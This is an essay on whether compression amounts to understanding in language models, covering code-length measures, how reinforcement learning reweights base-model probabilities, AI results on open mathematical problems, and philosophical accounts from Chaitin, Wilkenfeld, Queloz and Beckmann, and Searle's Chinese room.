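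Tools shortened the codes in all five settings that Qin and Zhang tried: reversed text, chess, proteins, question answering with retrieved documents, and stories whose meaning had to be preserved. Code length can detect progress on tasks so hard that every system fails, because a better system may need fewer hints even if it never succeeds unaided. But the code length doesn't include the tools, so a search tool that contained all the answers would bring it close to zero. The Hutter Prize prevents this by counting the size of the program. The experiments were small, and they don't show that systems with shorter codes do better at long, practical work.

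### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

Huang and colleagues left out post-trained models because these are no longer general-purpose compressors. The mathematics of reinforcement learning explains why. In a common form of it, training rewards good answers and charges a penalty for departing from the base model. It seeks the highest value of

average reward − β × D(new‖base)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in natural units, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

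new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the optimum because the first expression can be rewritten as β ln Z − β × D(new‖optimum). The first term is fixed, and D is smallest when the new model equals the optimum.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The base model gives the right one a probability of 0.1, because most people who answer the question online get it wrong. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β is 0.25.

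| Answer | Base probability | exp(reward ÷ β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.86 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The model now answers correctly 86% of the time instead of 10%. With a stronger penalty, β = 0.5, it would reach only 45%.

If 90% of people give the wrong answer, the base model can encode their answers at an average of 0.47 bits each. The new model is much more useful but compresses these answers less well. It uses an average of 2.56 bits each, more than five times as many, because it assigns a low probability to what people usually write.

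The result is still a distribution over tokens. For each next token, the optimal probability is

base probability × (average of exp(reward ÷ β) if the text continues with this token) ÷ (the same average before choosing it)

The averages cover all the ways the base model might finish the answer, so a token becomes more probable if it tends to lead to a good ending, even if the reward comes thousands of tokens later.

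After the base stage, therefore, compression is no longer a reliable guide to capability. Even before any reinforcement learning, the base model with the lowest loss isn't always the best one to train further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared base models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero. Models with a lower loss usually did better on reasoning tasks after further training, but in three of the five groups some did worse than models with a higher loss.

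### New abilities or old ones made reliable

Kelsey Piper and a reader disagreed about whether a chatbot's abilities come mainly from post-training or from the base model. Researchers have tested this by letting the base model and the post-trained model try each problem many times.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when given up to hundreds of attempts. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts, while a trained model that has settled on a wrong approach may never solve it. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made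 the models more reliable at what they could already do and had slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Base models can sometimes guess the right number in a mathematics problem, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is much less likely to work.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) also supports this view. Without changing the base model, its method favours complete answers that the model already gives a high probability. On several tests, the base model then performed about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning.

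Other experiments found new abilities. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. The model then solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model had failed on every attempt. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) used invented operations on strings of letters, which the model couldn't have seen before. The model first learned the single operations, then practised combining two of them by reinforcement learning. Afterwards it could also combine more than two. Training by imitating correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

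The formula only multiplies probabilities that the base model already assigns, but this is weak support for the first group, because a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Every possible answer is therefore "already present" in this sense, including proofs that nobody has found. No feasible number of attempts would produce a solution with a base probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, yet training can still reach it in stages if practice on easier problems makes the necessary steps more probable. A claim that an ability was there all along should therefore specify how many attempts the base model needs to show it. Yue and colleagues' results show that a few hundred are enough for many ordinary test problems.

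Reinforcement learning can create abilities from scratch, as it did when AlphaZero learned chess. In language models, the evidence suggests that it often improves abilities the base model already had and sometimes, with long training on suitable tasks, produces new ones.

### Open problems in mathematics

If language models only recombine their sources, they should fail at problems whose solutions nobody has written down. Mathematics is a good test of this, because a proof is either valid or not, and experts know which problems are open.

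In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model proved that some arrangements contain more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" (May 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

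There were many other such successes. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 through 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. A program might find counterexamples by trying many cases, but these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

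If "recombining sources" means stitching together or blurring passages of existing text, these results show that the models do more than that. A JPEG can lose details of a photograph, but it can't add a correct detail that the photograph never contained. If the phrase means combining known ideas in new ways, the models may well do that, as mathematicians do, but this implies no obvious limit on what they can achieve.

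Having a program or a person check proofs helps, but it can't replace a good source of candidates. A proof with 1,000 steps and just two options at each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to check. So even if a model writes variations on familiar proofs and the bad ones are thrown out, as a defender of the stronger claim could suggest, the model has to choose its steps far better than chance. That makes loose association between words a very unlikely explanation for these proofs, although the proofs don't show how the model chose its steps.

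The model wrote the proofs one token at a time, so it is still true that it "only predicts words" in producing its output, but it doesn't follow that such a system can't discover anything. The proofs don't refute the claim that models learn form without reference, because a computer can check a formal proof by its form alone, without any link between the symbols and things in the world. Success in mathematics is therefore no evidence that a model's word "coconut" refers to coconuts.

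## Is compressing something the same as understanding it?

In *On the Intelligibility of the Universe and the Notions of Simplicity, Complexity and Irreducibility* (2002), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin argues that "comprehension is compression", meaning that to understand something is to explain many facts with few theoretical assumptions. On this view, a scientific theory is a computer program that calculates the observations. A program as long as the observations is worthless as a theory, because even a list of coin tosses has a program of that length. In an essay in Inference, Chaitin compares a theory of this kind to paying off a ten-dollar debt by borrowing another ten dollars.

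Chaitin wants the program to reproduce the data exactly and rejects approximate or statistical theories. But measurements contain errors, and a program that reproduces them exactly must use bits to describe the errors, which nobody wants to understand. A two-part description avoids this problem by keeping the model separate from the errors. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* makes the related objection that Chaitin allows too few kinds of description, since Kolmogorov's measure was aimed at randomness.

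### From fewer laws to fewer bits

You can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding says that understanding seems harder to acquire than knowledge, and that its objects seem more interconnected. Philosophers of science developed this idea long before they discussed it in terms of bits. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate laws we have to accept. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for several laws that physicists had previously accepted separately.

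Counting laws is hard because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman therefore counted only laws that people could accept independently of each other. Philip Kitcher criticised this method and looked at patterns of argument instead. A science that derives many conclusions from a few patterns leaves fewer kinds of fact unexplained.

In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019) explains understanding in terms of description length instead of laws and arguments. He says one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first person can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. His best example is a fellow graduate student who memorised a long logic proof word for word to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have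 been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the plan of the proof and the rules of the system and can work out the rest.

The definition compares how well people understand something, and sets no minimum for understanding it at all. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long, though she has compressed nothing. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, can work out why it probably ran long and how he felt, so she understands his lateness better.

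Some ways of saving bits don't seem to improve understanding at all. A student could notice a run of similar symbols in the proof, remember a rule for that run, and memorise everything else. Wilkenfeld agrees that this wouldn't help, but replies that people hardly ever store proofs this way and that his account is about people. This is a reasonable defence of the definition for people, but it makes the definition of little use for language models, which might well store a proof this way.

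Wilkenfeld's definition also has an awkward consequence, which he accepts. Suppose 22 noisy measurements come from a simple quadratic curve, but a much more complicated curve fits them almost perfectly. If recording the complicated curve takes fewer bits than recording the simple one and all 22 errors, his definition implies that the complicated curve gives a better understanding of those measurements. He adds that the simple curve gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world, so whether a short description amounts to understanding depends on what it describes.

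### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann illustrate this point with two ways to shorten Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions, which he compiled over two decades. Kepler condensed them into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten them by abbreviating recurring terms, but the abbreviations wouldn't help you predict where Venus will be next month, as Kepler's laws do.

Kepler found a pattern in the planets' motion, while the stenographer found one in the way Brahe wrote, and changing the data shows the difference. If someone copied Brahe's tables into a different notation, the stenographer's abbreviations would become useless, but Kepler's laws would still hold. If someone used the old notation to record ships' positions, the abbreviations would still save space, but Kepler's laws would no longer help.

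Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because a learner can compress the same data by grasping different structures. They define understanding as having a mental model that preserves the connections within a subject well enough to predict and compress data about it. A mechanic with such a model of an engine can work out that a faulty thermostat will make it overheat. Compression is a by-product, since you don't need to store what you can predict. *Compressing Graphs* similarly treats what a person understands as a graph of connections that can be compressed.

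This seems a better account than the identity claim. It explains why understanding often comes with shorter descriptions, and why we can't tell from a file's size what the compressor has understood. The network in the orbit experiments, which failed on questions about forces, had at best a model like Kepler's.

### Short axioms and long proofs

Logic provides a case where a shorter theory makes thinking harder. Ordinary logic uses several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one is enough. The Sheffer stroke, written A ↑ B, means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes

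(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

Jean Nicod then reduced the axioms of this part of logic to a single formula. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this example in 1993 to argue that more unification doesn't always bring more understanding, since hardly anyone can reason in this system. Queloz and Beckmann's translation of "A if and only if B" has twelve letters instead of two. A shorter one, (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)), still has six.

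Wilkenfeld answers that most people could only memorise such formulas, so for them the system isn't compression. Queloz and Beckmann answer more precisely that the stroke shortens the model (here, the list of connectives and axioms) but lengthens the data (here, the everyday arguments that people want to write down). Because every argument gets longer while the list is shortened only once, the total description grows, as one would expect if the system makes reasoning harder.

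So the example shows that a shorter list of axioms doesn't always mean more understanding, but it doesn't refute the claim that a shorter total description does. Queloz and Beckmann add that for someone who studies logic itself, discovering that one connective can replace all the others is an advance.

### Why people want simple theories

Queloz and Beckmann describe learning as a search for the model with the smallest value of

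bits for future data given the model + λ × bits for the model

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. With λ = 1, this is the total from minimum description length. A learner can't measure future data, so in practice it uses past data.

They suggest that people value simplicity both because memory is limited and for social reasons. You rarely have time to watch a doctor treat hundreds of patients before deciding whether to trust that doctor, so you ask for an explanation. Teachers have only a few lessons to pass on what they know. Both situations favour knowledge that fits into a few clear principles.

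A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't face these demands. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which gives accurate predictions but is too complicated to state or teach. They put many neural networks and large climate models in this group. Historians, by contrast, often have simple schemes that make sense of wars and revolutions but predict little. The Othello network fits the description of opaque understanding fairly well, since it tracks the board with many local rules that nobody would teach a beginner.

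Among people, a good explanation is strong evidence of understanding, since it's hard to keep explaining a subject well without a model of it. But a language model has read millions of explanations and may be able to reproduce one without using it. Claude, for example, described the school method of addition after adding two numbers differently. A language model's explanation can still be correct and useful, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

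### A zip program and a craftsman

A zip program shortens a novel without understanding the story, so it looks like a counterexample to the idea that compression is a by-product of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does detect which strings repeat and which symbols are common. These are shallow patterns in the writing, and the program finds none in the events the writing describes.

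This preserves the link between compression and structure, but by their definition a zip program would seem to understand the repetition of strings, at least a little. Anyone who finds that absurd will say that a mental model must be more than a record of recent phrases, and the definition doesn't specify how much more. The reply does raise a better question, which is what structure language models have learned. It could be the structure of common phrases, of grammar, or of the world that people write about. Queloz and Beckmann stress that even grammar is a much deeper structure than an n-gram model captures.

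The opposite objection is that some understanding can't be compressed. A master craftsman may know exactly how to cut a piece of wood but be unable to state a rule. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, could not be reduced to rules either. Queloz and Beckmann give several replies:

- A mental model doesn't have to be in words. A chess grandmaster's feel for a position can be one.
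- Wise people don't store every detail of every case they have met. They do well in new cases, so they must have kept something more general.
- Prediction includes anticipating which features of a situation will matter and what it calls for.
- Compression comes in degrees, and practical wisdom is less compressed than physics.

The reply about new cases is the strongest, and it works well where someone can check the results. Experienced chicken sexers can tell male chicks from female but can't explain how. If they are right about chicks they have never seen, they must have learned something that applies beyond the chicks they trained on. But what they learned needn't be short, and could take up a large part of what they remember, as opaque understanding would.

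It is less convincing to broaden "prediction" to include judging what a situation calls for. Surprisal measures the probability someone assigned to what happened, and what a judge ought to decide isn't something that happens. A clerk might predict a wise judge's decisions perfectly and still be unable to explain why they are wise or notice when the judge makes a mistake. Compression is therefore more an analogy for moral understanding than a measure of it.

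### How models and people group things

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models form concepts as people do. The study used psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people had sorted or rated 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People find some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

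The researchers took the embeddings of these words from more than 40 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and used a program to group those that were close together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layers. BERT, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, so size alone didn't determine the score.

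The models matched people less well on typicality. If a model represented typicality as people do, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models of the kind behind today's chatbots, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.15, while BERT reached 0.38.

To compare compression with the loss of meaning, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a score:

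score = bits that the group reveals about the item + average squared distance from the centre of the group

A lower score is better. If eight items form two groups of four, naming an item's group narrows eight possibilities to four, so the first term is 1 bit. Smaller groups raise the first term, because naming one reveals more about the item, but they usually lower the second, because their members are more alike. The models' groups always scored better than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compact statistics, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

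The comparison favours the models, though, because the distances come from embeddings, and the program that formed the models' groups works by making those same distances small. People formed their categories for other purposes, so they could hardly do as well. The typicality result is more informative, but it mostly concerns single words as they enter the network. It doesn't show how well a model would rank birds by typicality if asked, as the psychologists asked people to do.

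Shani and colleagues also found no clear relation between this score and results on the exam questions in MMLU (the correlation was −0.20). That doesn't contradict the strong relation that Huang and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different kinds of compression. Huang and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is the only one of the two measures that has tracked ability so far, while the new score measures how tidily words fall into groups.

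### The Chinese room

For the philosopher John Searle, no amount of prediction would be enough for understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to a Yale program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, and such programs could give the same answer. Some researchers said the programs literally understood the stories.

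Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so in his view its understanding is "zero", rather than partial or incomplete.

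The argument also applies to compression. If the rules contained a large language model, Searle could use its probabilities to run an arithmetic coder by hand. He would compress the text into a very short file and still not know what it was about.

The most common objection is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher Jack Copeland's answer that something inside Searle might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Parts of your brain solve equations that let you catch a ball, even if you know nothing about them.

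A related reply is that running the program may create a second mind, with its own memories and opinions. If someone asks in Chinese what the speaker had for breakfast, the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast. These replies expose a gap in the argument, because Searle could fail to understand Chinese even if the process he carries out understands it. But they don't prove that anything in the room does understand Chinese.

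Other critics accept that the room understands nothing and want to connect it to the world. A robot with cameras and arms could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle says that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, such as numbers. In the octopus argument, the octopus lacks contact with the things people talk about, but Searle would deny that the program understands even if it had that contact. Many philosophers now think that words get their meaning partly from what causes people to use them. On such a theory, numbers from a camera pointed at a hamburger differ from random numbers, even if the man in the room can't tell them apart.

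Searle also rejects a system that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes arranged like those neurons, and thinks the pipes obviously understand nothing. His argument here depends heavily on intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare it to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. Similarly, a man shuffling paper may be a poor guide to what the same process could do at full speed.

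Searle's more general argument is that programs are only syntax, rules for handling symbols by their form, and that syntax alone can't produce meaning. David Chalmers parodied this by pointing out that a recipe is also only syntax, and syntax isn't enough to make anything crumbly, yet following the recipe produces a crumbly cake. In the same way, a running program is a physical process with effects that the written program doesn't have. The parody shows that "it can't understand" doesn't follow from "it's only symbols", but whether running a language model produces understanding is still an open question.

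### What a code length could show

By 2010 Searle had restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness and of thoughts being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support this change. Others think understanding requires explaining a subject, dealing with new cases, or having contact with the world. A system could have some of these without the rest, and compression is better evidence for some than for others.

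The ability to apply what was learned to new cases is the easiest part of understanding to test, if the data include such cases. A low code length on news written after a model was trained shows that what it learned applies to new text of that kind, but not that it can do a different task. To test whether it can, researchers have to count the bits it needs on that task, such as predicting forces instead of positions.

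Compression can also measure whether an explanation works. Queloz and Beckmann describe an explanation as an attempt to give someone else a model that makes the facts less surprising. Suppose a student faces ten new questions with four possible answers each and has no idea which are right. The correct answers have a total surprisal of 20 bits. If the student gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2 after hearing the explanation, the total falls to 10 bits. If the questions were chosen afterwards, the explanation can't have done this by listing the answers. This shows only that the explanation helps the student, not that whoever gave it reached their own answers in the same way.

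Contact with the world is harder to test by compression. If a model needs fewer bits for a caption when it also receives the photograph, it has learned some connection between words and pictures. People who think meaning comes from such connections would take this as some evidence of understanding, though Searle would not. Some philosophers also require the right history. Fred Dretske held that a perfect copy of a person, created by chance when lightning struck a swamp, would have no real beliefs, because it had never learned anything from the world. The copy would make the same predictions as the person, so measuring code length could not distinguish them.

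Compression also can't show whether a system is conscious, because a conscious system and an unconscious one that gave the same probabilities would produce identical compressed files. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience needs other evidence to judge whether a system understands, such as a well-supported theory of which physical processes produce experience.
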